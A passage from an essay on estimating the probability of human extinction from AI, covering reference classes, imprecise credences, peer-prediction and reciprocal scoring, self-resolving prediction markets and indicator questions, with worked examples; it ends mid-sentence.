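A defender of p(doom) might answer that a credence is a degree of belief, so it doesn't need a reference class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued against this kind of reply in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007).

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate the problem with a well-known example. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid to get in. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only person who is both a scout and a Canadian. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if we go by the whole crowd, 10% if we go by the scouts and 33% if we go by the Canadians. (Taken literally, these figures clear Alfred. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both. Real cases rarely work out so neatly.)

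Frequencies depend on the choice of reference class. Hájek argues that degrees of belief do too, if they are to be useful. Suppose a woman puts extinction from AI at 10%. If her reason is that about a tenth of similar things have ended badly, she has already decided what counts as similar. If she has no such reason, and would consider any coherent number just as good, she avoids the problem, but then it is unclear why she or anyone else should act on her number.

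Hájek thinks that treating every probability as conditional on some description can solve part of the problem. There is then one chance that Alfred paid given that he is a scout and another given that he is Canadian, but no single chance that he paid. Hájek concedes that people still have to decide which of these probabilities to use. Forecasters face the same decision with AI. Cosmos Institute argues that only the forecaster's choice settles whether extinction by AI counts as a case of new technology going wrong, of a catastrophe for a whole species, or of an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence.

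Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two models that seem equally accurate overall but often disagree about which patients will need to come back. The hospital can count how many patients return among those to whom the first model gives much higher probabilities than the second. At least one model must be wrong about that group, and the hospital can use the result to improve it. This test requires many cases, so it can't be used for a single patient or a single event such as human extinction.

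Still, some reference classes are better than others. People with Alfred's shoe size, for example, are a poor basis for estimating his honesty. Because no class is uniquely correct, data alone cannot determine the number, but people can still have better or worse reasons for choosing a class.

### Numbers that the world cannot correct

*Not Even Wrong*, the Cosmos Institute essay, makes a different objection: no feedback can correct these numbers. It begins with John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. If Graunt had doubled the figure, the records would have shown the mistake. Similarly, if an epidemiologist had said in early 2020 that COVID killed 10% of those infected instead of 1%, hospital data would soon have shown the error. But a forecaster can raise her p(doom) from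 5% to 7.5% by imagining a different route to disaster, and no data will contradict her. Cosmos Institute concludes that such a number describes the forecaster, gives no information about the world, and could match the real risk only by luck.

This is also why Cosmos Institute insists on Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that a person can always state a degree of belief and so turn uncertainty into a number. Cosmos Institute accepts this only when people can later test the number against what happens. Otherwise, it says, people should either treat p(doom) as a rough heuristic and stop multiplying it by the value of humanity's future, or hold it to the standards of a serious input to policy.

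The objection goes too far if it means that a credence is meaningless whenever nobody will learn the answer. A jury may never find out whether a defendant was guilty, but some jurors still judge the evidence better than others. Cosmos Institute itself calls Andreessen's p(doom) of 0% a mistake because nobody can rule out something that has never been tested, and that criticism doesn't depend on knowing the outcome.

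It also goes too far in saying that no outcome could settle a disagreement between 95% and 50%. If powerful AI arrives and humanity survives, the person who said 50% will have given that outcome ten times the probability that the person who said 95% did. Survival would be substantial evidence against the 95% estimate, though it wouldn't refute it. The objection is much stronger for lower numbers. Survival is only 1.1 times as likely at a 1% risk as at a 10% risk, so it would do almost nothing to settle the disagreement between Hubinger and someone who says 1%.

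Cosmos Institute would prefer researchers to test claims that can fail, such as whether a particular training method makes a model deceptive. It points out that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They fund several approaches, look for cheap, reversible steps, and ask for visible progress before spending more. Harford adds that even an accurate number may be the wrong thing to know. A maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

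Governments that avoid the number still have to divide their money between AI and pandemics, however, and any division implies some view of how much each matters. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) is too uncertain to argue for any particular position, but he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected benefit would be over eight million lives. This argument doesn't require a p(doom), because the benefit is the same whether the risk starts at 1% or 30%. But the 0.1 is also a guess, and it is harder to check than a p(doom), because nobody will ever see what would have happened without the mathematicians.

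### Two ideal reasoners who never agree

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that two perfect reasoners with unlimited computing power could have the same evidence and still disagree enormously about the probability of human extinction. If so, human limitations are not the only obstacle to finding a single right number.

The post calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a giant asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations of orbits bring everyone's estimates together. To show that p(doom) is different, the post imagines two reasoners who each write their hypotheses in a formal language, like a programming language. Both favor simple hypotheses, halving a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit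 it takes to write down. But what counts as simple depends on the language. One reasoner's language might have a short description for a future in which AI deceives its makers and takes over, and the other's for a future in which institutions adapt and people live much longer. The post loosely models the first reasoner on Yudkowsky and the second on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

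Both reasoners update by multiplying their odds by how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. If all the evidence so far was equally probable under both, the multiplier is 1 and each reasoner keeps their starting odds.

Suppose one group of hypotheses gives a 90% chance of extinction and another gives 1%. In the first reasoner's language the high-risk group is 5 bits shorter, so she starts with odds of 32 to 1 in its favour. In the second reasoner's language it is 5 bits longer, so he starts with odds of 32 to 1 against it. Their overall probabilities of extinction are

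First reasoner: (32 × 90% + 1 × 1%) / 33 ≈ 87%

Second reasoner: (1 × 90% + 32 × 1%) / 33 ≈ 4%

More generally, if the two groups give extinction probabilities *h* and *l*, and each language favours its own group by *d* bits, the gap between the reasoners is

(*h* − *l*) × [1 − 2/(1 + 2ᵈ)]

As *d* grows, the gap approaches *h* − *l*, the whole distance between the two groups. The post's theorem is a version of this that also allows for weak evidence and a few hypotheses outside both groups.

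The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that present evidence about AI hardly favours either group. The assumption is plausible if, under the high-risk hypotheses, nothing terrible happens until AI is strong enough to take over, because uneventful years before that point are then no evidence against them. But the post says that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the disagreement untouched, which is true only if AI stays below that point throughout. If powerful AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone each year, the chance of a thousand safe years would be about 0.004%. If evidence favoured the low-risk group by a million to one, both reasoners in the example would end up at about 1%.

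The theorem also assumes that the two languages favour opposite groups by several bits. Nobody has measured whether real worldviews differ in this way, and the post acknowledges that people don't literally reason like this. The theorem does limit the disagreement, based on how many bits it takes to translate one language into the other. But the limit is loose, since a translation of only 20 bits would let their odds differ by a factor of a million or more.

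The post also argues that new evidence could drive the reasoners further apart. If an AI system finds many unknown security flaws, one may see a sign that AI is getting out of control, while the other sees a warning that will lead governments to act. Such a discovery can move their estimates in opposite directions, but only if they disagree about how likely it was under each hypothesis. Different starting odds are not enough. The post proposes that rival camps agree in advance on what a particular event would mean.

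Its last argument concerns definitions of doom such as "permanent loss of humanity's potential". No limited period of observation can confirm that a loss is permanent, because humanity might recover later. A computer program that sorts simulated futures into "doom" and "not doom" has to stop at some point, so it will misclassify some of them. The post offers a proof that making such a program more accurate requires extra detail that neither calculation nor data can supply. This is a good reason to avoid such definitions, but it doesn't apply to "no humans will be alive on 1 January 2100", which a program can check by running the simulation to that date.

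### Giving a range instead

If the evidence doesn't support a single number, a forecaster can give a range. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain between 50% and 70% because the data are limited. Such a set of probabilities is called a *credal set*, and a person who holds one has an *imprecise credence*. A range can show how little someone knows, which a single number can't. Someone might say 50% both for a coin she knows is fair and for a question she knows nothing about, but she would give a range from 0% to 100% only for the question.

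Ordinary scoring rules can't score a range, so a forecaster who has one must report a single number. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in a footnote that if she can attach weights to the probabilities in her range, she will get the best expected score by reporting their weighted mean. In a lopsided range, the mean can be well above the median. If she gives equal weight to 0.01%, 1% and 10%, she should report about 3.7%, although her median is 1%.

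A fixed rule that scores the range itself cannot reliably reward honesty. If a rule rewards people with precise beliefs for honesty, someone who believes exactly 20% must expect a better score from saying "20%" than from saying "between 10% and 30%". A forecaster whose honest answer is "between 10% and 30%" thinks the true figure may well be 20%, and if it is, she too would do better by saying "20%". So honesty is not clearly her best option. Singh and colleagues prove, in line with earlier results, that the only fixed rules under which an honest range is never worse than another report are those that give every report the same score, which leaves nobody with a reason to be honest.

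Their solution is to give the forecaster a share of whatever the decision-maker gains by acting on the forecast. If the forecaster knows exactly how the decision-maker will turn a range into a decision, she can report the single number that leads to the same decision and earn just as much. So the decision-maker waits for the report and then chooses at random how much weight to give each end of the range.

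Suppose the forecaster's honest range is 1% to 20%. If she reports only 5%, the decision-maker will act on 5% whatever the weights. If she reports the full range, the decision-maker might act on 3% with one set of weights and 15% with another. Each is also the number the forecaster would want used if she applied the same weights to her own beliefs. Singh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reporting the honest range gives her the highest expected payment.

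This depends on the forecaster accepting the random weights as a way to settle her doubts. If she settles them another way, a single number may serve her just as well. The payment also depends on the outcome, so the method can reward honest ranges about rain but not about extinction.

People can use a range to make decisions even if nobody can score it. Take the earlier safety measure, which costs 1 unit and is worth buying if the risk is above 1%. Someone whose range is 2% to 20% should buy it and doesn't need to narrow the range. Someone whose range is 0.1% to 0.8% should refuse. A range of 0.3% to 12% includes the threshold, so someone with that range needs another rule to decide.

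One option is to average the two ends of the range, which gives about 6%. Another is to prepare for the worst case, which is 12%. At a cost of 1, the measure is worth taking under either rule. If it costs 8, the threshold rises to 8%, so it is worth taking only under the worst-case rule. A third option is to repeat the calculation with different probabilities to see how far the answer depends on them. According to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, Bostrom does this for every p(doom) from 1% to 99% in a paper on when to build superintelligence.

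Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is itself a rule for dealing with a range, because a policy that has to help even when the risk is negligible has to pass at the bottom of the range. A measure whose only benefit is to prevent extinction always fails that test, however high the top of the range is. Governments that follow this advice therefore treat such measures as if they believed the risk was close to zero. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways asked for policies that also make sense if the risk is high.

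The hardest problem with using a range is choosing its ends. Under the worst-case rule, the government in the example should pay up to 12 units if the range ends at 12%, and up to 30 if it ends at 30%. So someone who thinks nobody can justify a p(doom) of 10% now has to justify an upper limit. titotal points out that a person who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than a few thousand and less than 20 billion, but that the probability of extinction has no such obvious limits. In one survey, AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction in the next five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

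Trying to be modest doesn't settle where the range should begin and end either. titotal imagines Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes, being asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed doesn't want to seem overconfident, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 0.007%, some 700 times lower. Likewise, someone who gives a range of 1% to 20% for extinction has ruled out one in a million, even if the range sounds humble. If she wants to rule out nothing, her range has to run from 0% to 100%. Under the worst-case rule, she would then fund almost any measure, and without a rule of that kind she couldn't use the range to decide whether to fund even the cheapest one.

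A range is still easier for her to justify than a single number. She might have good reasons to think the risk is above 1% but none for choosing 5% over 15%, and she needs only the former to decide on the measure that costs 1 unit.

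## Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Someone who wants a single number but cannot wait for the outcome can at least compare forecasts with one another. *Peer scoring* is any method that grades a forecast by other people's forecasts instead of by what happens. Its large advantage for extinction is that organisers can pay a forecaster next week, whether or not humanity dies out in 2080, so she no longer gains by reporting zero. The difficulty is ensuring that she earns the most by answering honestly when her answer is graded only against other people's.

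The economist John Maynard Keynes described this difficulty in 1936 by comparing the stock market to a newspaper contest. Readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average picks of all readers. A reader who wants to win should ignore her own taste and pick the faces she expects the others to pick, while the others try to do the same.

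Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, show how such a contest can discourage experts from reporting what they know. Suppose organisers ask which US state is closest to Africa and reward people whose answers match other people's. Most people guess Florida. An expert knows that the answer is Maine, but if she expects the others to say Florida, she has a better chance of the reward if she says Florida too. A well-informed forecaster who disagreed with most others about extinction would likewise have an incentive to report their view instead of her own.

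*Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, tries to fix this by treating each answer as evidence about the next one. Lehmann illustrates it with the review of academic papers. Suppose reviewers like 30% of all drafts, but 60% of the drafts that another reviewer has liked. They then like about 17% of the drafts that another reviewer has disliked. The editor therefore treats "I liked it" as a 60% forecast that a second reviewer will like the draft, and "I disliked it" as a 17% forecast, and gives the first reviewer a Brier score once the second has answered. If the first reviewer liked the draft and expects the second to be honest, she believes the 60% forecast, so she expects to score best by saying that she liked it.

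Reviewers can score even better by agreeing to reject every draft. This gives them an average Brier score of 0.03, compared with about 0.17 for honest reviewers (lower is better). In 2014, Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction in a simple repeated game, and the players soon learned to coordinate on untrue answers that paid more. According to Lehmann, people who received a fixed fee were more honest.

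### Prelec's truth serum

An editor who uses peer prediction also has to know in advance how often reviewers agree. In 2004 Dražen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, published a method that does without this knowledge, the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer *k* gets

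score = ln(*x̄ₖ* / *ȳₖ*) + *w* × Σⱼ *x̄ⱼ* ln(*yⱼ* / *x̄ⱼ*)

Here *x̄* is the share of people who choose an answer, *ȳ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, *y* is her own prediction, and *w* is a positive weight. The first term rewards her for choosing an answer that is more common than people predicted. The sum rewards her for accurately predicting other people's answers. It is zero if she predicts every share correctly and negative otherwise.

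This rewards honesty because a person's own view is slight evidence about what others think. Suppose organisers ask a large group of experts whether the risk of extinction this century is above 5%. The experts all start out treating two cases as equally likely: either 40% of them privately think "yes", or only 10% do. A "yes" view is four times as likely in the first case, so an expert who holds it now gives that case an 80% chance and predicts that 34% will say "yes". An expert who thinks "no" gives it a 40% chance and predicts 22%. If everyone answers honestly, the first term of the score is as follows.

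| Answer | If 40% think "yes" | If 10% think "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +0.42 | −0.83 |
| "No" | −0.20 | +0.16 |

If 40% of the experts think "yes", that answer wins even though most of them disagree with it, because on average they predicted that only 26% would choose it. An expert who thinks "yes" expects a score of 0.17 for answering "yes" and −0.12 for answering "no". An expert who thinks "no" expects 0.02 for answering "no" and −0.33 for answering "yes". Each expert expects the highest score from answering truthfully, provided that the others do too.

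The incentive depends on people not knowing how common each view is. If a survey has just shown that 30% of experts think "yes", everyone will predict 30%, and the first term will be zero for both answers. Newspapers and researchers have published many surveys of p(doom), so experts can already predict much of the result, which weakens the incentive. The experts must also share starting beliefs, and people with very different views of AI may not.

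Lehmann found that experimenters rarely explain the formula and usually just promise people that honesty will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it often works. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people making real donations gave away 44% of their earnings. People making a hypothetical choice said they would give 77%, or 47% if they received the promise. This is good evidence that the promise affects people's answers, but poor evidence that the formula does. When other researchers applied the formula to experts' long-term forecasts of oil prices, it gave good scores for predicting a rise of 11% to 25% or of more than 50%, and a bad score for predicting anything in between.

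### Anna, Bob and Charlie

In *reciprocal scoring*, the method of Karger and colleagues, organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two groups that cannot communicate, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. Each forecaster expects the other group to be skilled and hard-working, so the best way to predict its median should be to work out the right answer.

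Karger and colleagues show with a small example that this does not follow automatically. Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. If all three say 500 million, nobody gains by changing their own answer, but the same is true if all three say 100 million or 0. Game theorists call each of these outcomes an *equilibrium*. The organiser does not know the right answer, so she cannot tell from three matching forecasts which equilibrium the forecasters have reached.

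Now suppose that Anna always does the modelling, that Bob and Charlie know somebody in the group does, and that everyone expects serious modelling to produce the same answer. Then only the 500 million equilibrium is left. However, Anna would have done the modelling even without the scoring rule, and the rule makes the other two follow her. It is also hard to assume that serious work leads everyone to the same answer about extinction, since the experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued for months and their forecasts remained far apart.

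Karger and colleagues also give a more general model, in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. The true value is *θ*. A forecaster who puts in effort *e*, at a cost *C*(*e*), gets an estimate of *θ* that is right on average and has variance 1/*e*. She then chooses her report *f* to make the following as large as possible, where *f̄* is the average of the other reports:

−*a*(*f* − *θ*)² − *b*(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*)

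The number *a* measures how much she cares about being right, and *b* is the size of the prize for matching the others. Setting the slope with respect to *f* to zero gives

best report = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] × (her estimate of *θ*) + [*b*/(*a* + *b*)] × (her estimate of *f̄*)

(The 2021 paper leaves out the division by *a* + *b*, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) include in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.) In the model everyone's errors are independent and cancel out on average, so she expects the others' average to equal her own estimate of the truth. The two parts of the formula are then the same number, and she reports what she believes. A bigger prize also makes her work harder. Her expected loss from a poor estimate is (*a* + *b*)/*e*, so if each unit of effort costs *c*, she chooses *e* = √((*a* + *b*)/*c*), and quadrupling *a* + *b* doubles her effort.

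The result changes if she thinks the others are wrong. Suppose she puts the risk of extinction at 10%, expects the others to say 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best report is 4%. If everyone in both groups is in her position, both medians will be 4%, and the organisers will see perfect agreement on a number nobody believes. A larger prize would make them work harder, but it would also pull their reports closer to 2%.

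Karger and colleagues have several answers to this. They choose forecasters with good records, so that nobody has much reason to expect the others to be biased. For private information, they suggest large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one reader can't move the team's median alone, so she also has to persuade her teammates that the article matters. Keeping team membership secret makes collusion harder, and asking people to explain their forecasts discourages laziness.

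### Two experiments

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested how people respond to such incentives. They asked 1,284 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies, to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as Covid cases in New York, the price of oil and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, participants gave a middle estimate and four other figures to show the range. The lowest figure was one they thought had a 5% chance of being too high, and the highest was one they thought had a 95% chance.

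The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. In the Brier group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they went to those whose forecasts were closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, the researchers awarded the prizes by lottery. The table shows each group's median error, standardised so that the control group's mean is zero. Lower numbers are better.

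| Group | Middle estimate only | All five figures |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The Brier and reciprocal groups did equally well on the middle estimates, the main measure, and both beat the control group. They also worked about equally hard, with the typical participant spending 44 minutes on the survey in the reciprocal group and 41 in the Brier group, compared with 37 in the control group.

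On the secondary measure, which uses all five figures, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03). This is weak evidence against using reciprocal scoring for rare disasters, where forecasts depend on the ends of the range, because the measure rewards narrow ranges even when they don't reflect the forecaster's beliefs. It adds up the squared distances between the five figures and the outcome, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the same number five times. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and the same width on the other two, so the Brier group may have scored better because of its narrower ranges rather than greater knowledge.

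Lehmann raises the more serious problem that participants in the reciprocal group did not have to predict people who were trying to predict them. They predicted a separate panel of experts and were told that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, so they hardly faced Bob and Charlie's temptation to settle on an easy answer. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people will work as hard to match a panel they trust as to match reality, but it is much weaker evidence about what two groups of experts would do if each had to guess the other's answer.

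The second experiment was closer to the full method. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid in 2020 and 2021. They also estimated how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of eleven policies or either of two combinations of policies. Karger and colleagues paid each forecaster according to how close her estimates were to the other team's median.

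The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. The forecasters expected the most from a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would save over 40,000 lives in 2020. They expected the least from a $20 billion prize for a vaccine. Later research partly supports the ranking. It found that banning gatherings of more than 50 people had little effect, as the forecasters predicted, but it found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they thought would be the most effective single policy.

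Unlike these policy estimates, the forecasts of actual deaths can be checked. The forecasters' median was about 280,000 for 2020 and 110,000 for 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 deaths in 2020, and just under 317,000 in 2021 by the end of September alone. The forecasters had typically given only a 5% chance that deaths in 2021 would exceed 300,000. A forecaster whose estimate for 2021 matched her peers' median exactly would still have been too low by a factor of nearly three.

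Karger and colleagues also sent the forecasters an anonymous survey. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed and seven said they sometimes had not. Seven people gave the most common reason for departing from their beliefs, which was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. The website had shown them that median after the first four days. It had become a *focal point*, an answer that people converge on because they expect everyone else to notice it.

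### Markets that close without an answer

Reciprocal scoring keeps the groups apart, so neither can learn from the other. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a method in which forecasters see all earlier forecasts. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. A *self-resolving* market pays forecasters according to the last forecast instead of the event.

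Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what she knows and states a new probability. After every forecast there is a small, fixed chance that the market closes. When it does, the last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and the organisers pay everyone else according to how much she moved the market towards the final forecast. If the previous forecast was *q₀*, hers is *q* and the last one is *r*, she gets

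*r* ln(*q*/*q₀*) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q₀*)]

This is her expected improvement in log score if the event happens with probability *r*. Suppose she raises the forecast from 5% to 10%. If the last forecast, *r*, is 12%, she earns 0.036 units. If it is 4%, she loses 0.024. She comes out ahead if it is above about 7%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so forecasters who all copy each other earn nothing. This is an advantage over the game with Anna, Bob and Charlie, who could win the full prize by all saying 0.

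The method relies on the last forecaster knowing more than the earlier ones. A coherent forecaster expects new evidence, on average, to leave her credence unchanged. So if later forecasters believe her report and add their own evidence to it, she should expect the last forecast to equal her credence on average.

A forecaster may still be tempted to exaggerate, because matching forecasts earn more when they are close to 0% or 100%. She could gain by making the last forecaster more certain than the evidence justifies. The organisers therefore pay only forecasters who are far enough from the last one. If enough independent evidence arrives after her forecast, exaggerating it hardly affects the final one.

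The number of later forecasters needed depends on how much each one knows. Suppose each has one independent clue about whether the event will happen, and the organisers want to guarantee that the earlier forecaster expects the last forecast to be within one percentage point of her own belief. By Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, 21 later forecasters are enough if each clue is right 80% of the time. The number rises to 149 if the clues are right 60% of the time, and to about 1,700 if they are right 52% of the time, which may be generous for clues about extinction.

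Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. They assume that all forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, and know this about each other. Forecasters must also start from the same beliefs, and each piece of evidence must lead to a different forecast, so that others can work out what evidence the forecaster saw. Each forecaster must have some information, but not too much, and their evidence must be independent given the outcome.

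For extinction forecasts, the assumptions of shared starting beliefs and independent evidence are the hardest to meet. People who put the risk at 1% probably didn't start from the same beliefs as people who put it at 90%. When a hundred forecasters have read the same few essays, the hundredth forecast adds very little independent evidence.

The last forecaster is also "extremely powerful", according to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), which considers using these markets to decide how relevant one claim is to another. The paper adds that the method is hard to run if anyone may join. One remedy it mentions is to pick a new reference forecaster at random every so often. Srinivasan and colleagues had considered replacing the reference forecaster while the market runs, but warned that the organisers' costs could then grow without limit.

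The blog post *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024) notes that if a tenth of the traders are trying to manipulate the result, there is a one in ten chance that one of them will trade last. It also asks whether such a market could help forecast whether AI will destroy humanity. It could help if weak evidence builds up over the years, so that later traders know more than earlier ones. But if AI takes over without warning, the last trader before the disaster will know no more than the first, and the market will tend to miss that danger.

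### What people have tested since

Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments the most important next step. The experiments that Lehmann reviews used simpler markets, which pay traders according to the closing price. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, compared such markets with ordinary ones. Participants saw balls drawn from an urn and traded on the share that were black, and the two kinds of market were equally accurate. But Lehmann notes that very few participants passed a test of whether they understood the rules, so they may not have known that the two kinds differed. In a smaller experiment by Slamka and colleagues, with 78 people, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than ordinary ones, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

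Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods and calls the evidence for them "limited and generally weak". Two recent experiments in the review are more encouraging. Atanasov and colleagues studied low-probability events and scored participants against a combination of others' forecasts. Participants scored this way were more accurate than those with no incentive, and about as accurate as those scored with the Brier score. This is probably the most relevant result for extinction, although the researchers could check the outcomes of the events they studied.

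In the other experiment, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee had people guess which of two boxes was the right one. Participants could do a boring task to earn a marble drawn from the right box as a clue. They did the most tasks when betting on the truth, fewer when betting on other people's answers, and fewest when they had no incentive. Unusually, the researchers explained the payments in full. The results suggest that peer scoring can get people to look for evidence, though less effectively than scoring against the truth.

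*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market in which traders can submit evidence as well as probabilities, with payouts based on that evidence. It rejects peer prediction as a way to check whether the evidence is sound and uses a language model as the judge instead. This requires trusting the model rather than a panel of people.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) studied a different remedy for questions that take a long time to settle, paying traders interest while they wait. The traders were ten AI agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with $10,000 each. In trial runs, agents told to avoid risk put most or all of their money elsewhere and rarely traded, so the experimenter left them out. AI traders could cheaply supply the hundreds of forecasters that a self-resolving market may need. But ten copies of one model were trained on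 the same data, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who had studied the question separately.

### When the question is extinction

In the 2021 experiment, matching the superforecasters was a sensible way to be accurate, because they had earned their reputation by forecasting prices, elections and epidemics, whose outcomes later became known. No panel has a record like that on human extinction. A forecaster who tries to match one anyway is hoping that skill at forecasting events over the next year or so carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

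If the skill doesn't carry over, the score will not show it. Suppose the true risk is 10%, but everyone underestimates it for the same reason and both groups report 2%. Everyone collects the full prize. A forecaster who sees the mistake and reports 10% loses money. The prize depends only on *f* − *f̄*, so adding the same error to both doesn't change it. More groups or bigger prizes would not help if all the groups made the same mistake. Everyone could equally overestimate the risk.

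Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who want to use reciprocal scoring for existential risks, accept that agreement between teams "is no guarantee of truth". They call peer scores a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they demonstrably reduce random variation or bias, or help to predict events that people can check. One of their proposals is to ask for a peer-scored forecast alongside every long-range forecast of an event, and to measure how quickly the two diverge as the horizon lengthens, using questions that do get answers. They expect, but have not yet shown, that peer-scored forecasts will lose accuracy more slowly, because forecasters get feedback within days.

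The best answer also depends on the choice of panel. A forecaster scored on matching superforecasters should give a low number, and one scored on matching researchers worried about AI should give a higher one. The same person could do well at both without changing her mind about extinction. Karger and colleagues mention a version in which forecasters predict what members of several rival schools of thought will say. A good score on that task shows that a forecaster understands the disagreement, but not which school is right.

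Published forecasts create a further problem. In a tournament that itself used reciprocal scoring, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, and that figure is now public. If organisers ask two new groups of superforecasters the same question, each person can look up the old figure, expect the others to do the same, and report something close to it. The new medians would then also be close to 0.38%, and would look like independent confirmation. Organisers could hide the new groups' medians during the tournament, which might have helped in the Covid experiment, but the old median would still be public. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock say it is "critical" that forecasters cannot know in advance what the other team is inclined to believe.

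Paying by squared distance makes the old figure even more attractive, because it gives people little reason to think hard about small probabilities. If the prize is $1,000 minus $1,000 times the squared distance, a forecaster who says 0.1% when the other group's median is 1% loses only eight cents. Organisers could instead measure the distance between the logarithms of the two forecasts, so that being wrong by a factor of ten is expensive even when the probabilities are small. This would encourage forecasters to predict the other group's median more carefully, but they would also lose more money for disagreeing with it.

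Peer scores can still identify good forecasters on ordinary questions. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock combined forecasters' scores on settled questions in past tournaments with their peer scores on unsettled ones. The combination predicted who would turn out to be accurate better than scores on settled questions alone, especially early on, when few questions had settled. Peer scores alone predicted later accuracy very well in one dataset but hardly at all in another. These forecasters also expected organisers to score them against the outcomes, which gave them a reason to try to be accurate that nobody has when forecasting extinction.

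A good peer score on extinction shows that a forecaster knows what a particular group of people will say. It may also show that she has worked hard and understood their reasons. But if a panel's estimate of 0.38% is too low by a factor of ten, a forecaster who matches it exactly is too low by the same factor.

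## Forecasting earlier and conditional events instead

Anyone who gives extinction a 5% chance has also committed herself to how that number will change as events unfold. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system will cause a serious, unintended accident by 2030. An earlier event like this, which people can check, is an *indicator*. As in Hickman's example of the power grid, her 5% has to be the weighted average of her estimates with and without an accident (the law of total probability). If an accident would take her up to 13%, its absence has to take her down to 3%:

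0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%

The rule also caps her probability of extinction after an accident at 25%, because 0.2 × 25% already equals the whole 5%. At 25%, she would have to believe that extinction is impossible without an accident first.

A tournament can score her 20% forecast in 2030, when she will probably still be alive to be rewarded for accuracy. Forecasting indicators therefore avoids the problem that extinction forecasts can never be scored, but it helps us estimate the risk of extinction only if how the indicators turn out would change what people believe about that risk.

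### How much an indicator is worth

The *value of information* of a question is how much a forecaster expects its answer to improve her forecast of the final outcome. Using the Brier score, someone at 5% expects a penalty of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A perfect indicator would reduce this to zero, so no question can be worth more than 0.0475 to her. The accident question is worth the average squared change in her forecast:

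0.2 × (0.13 − 0.05)² + 0.8 × (0.03 − 0.05)² = 0.0016

That is about 3.4% of the maximum. She expects to know the answer in 2030 and still be almost as uncertain about extinction as she is now.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use the log score instead. If an answer moves a forecast from *p* to *q*, they measure the gain as

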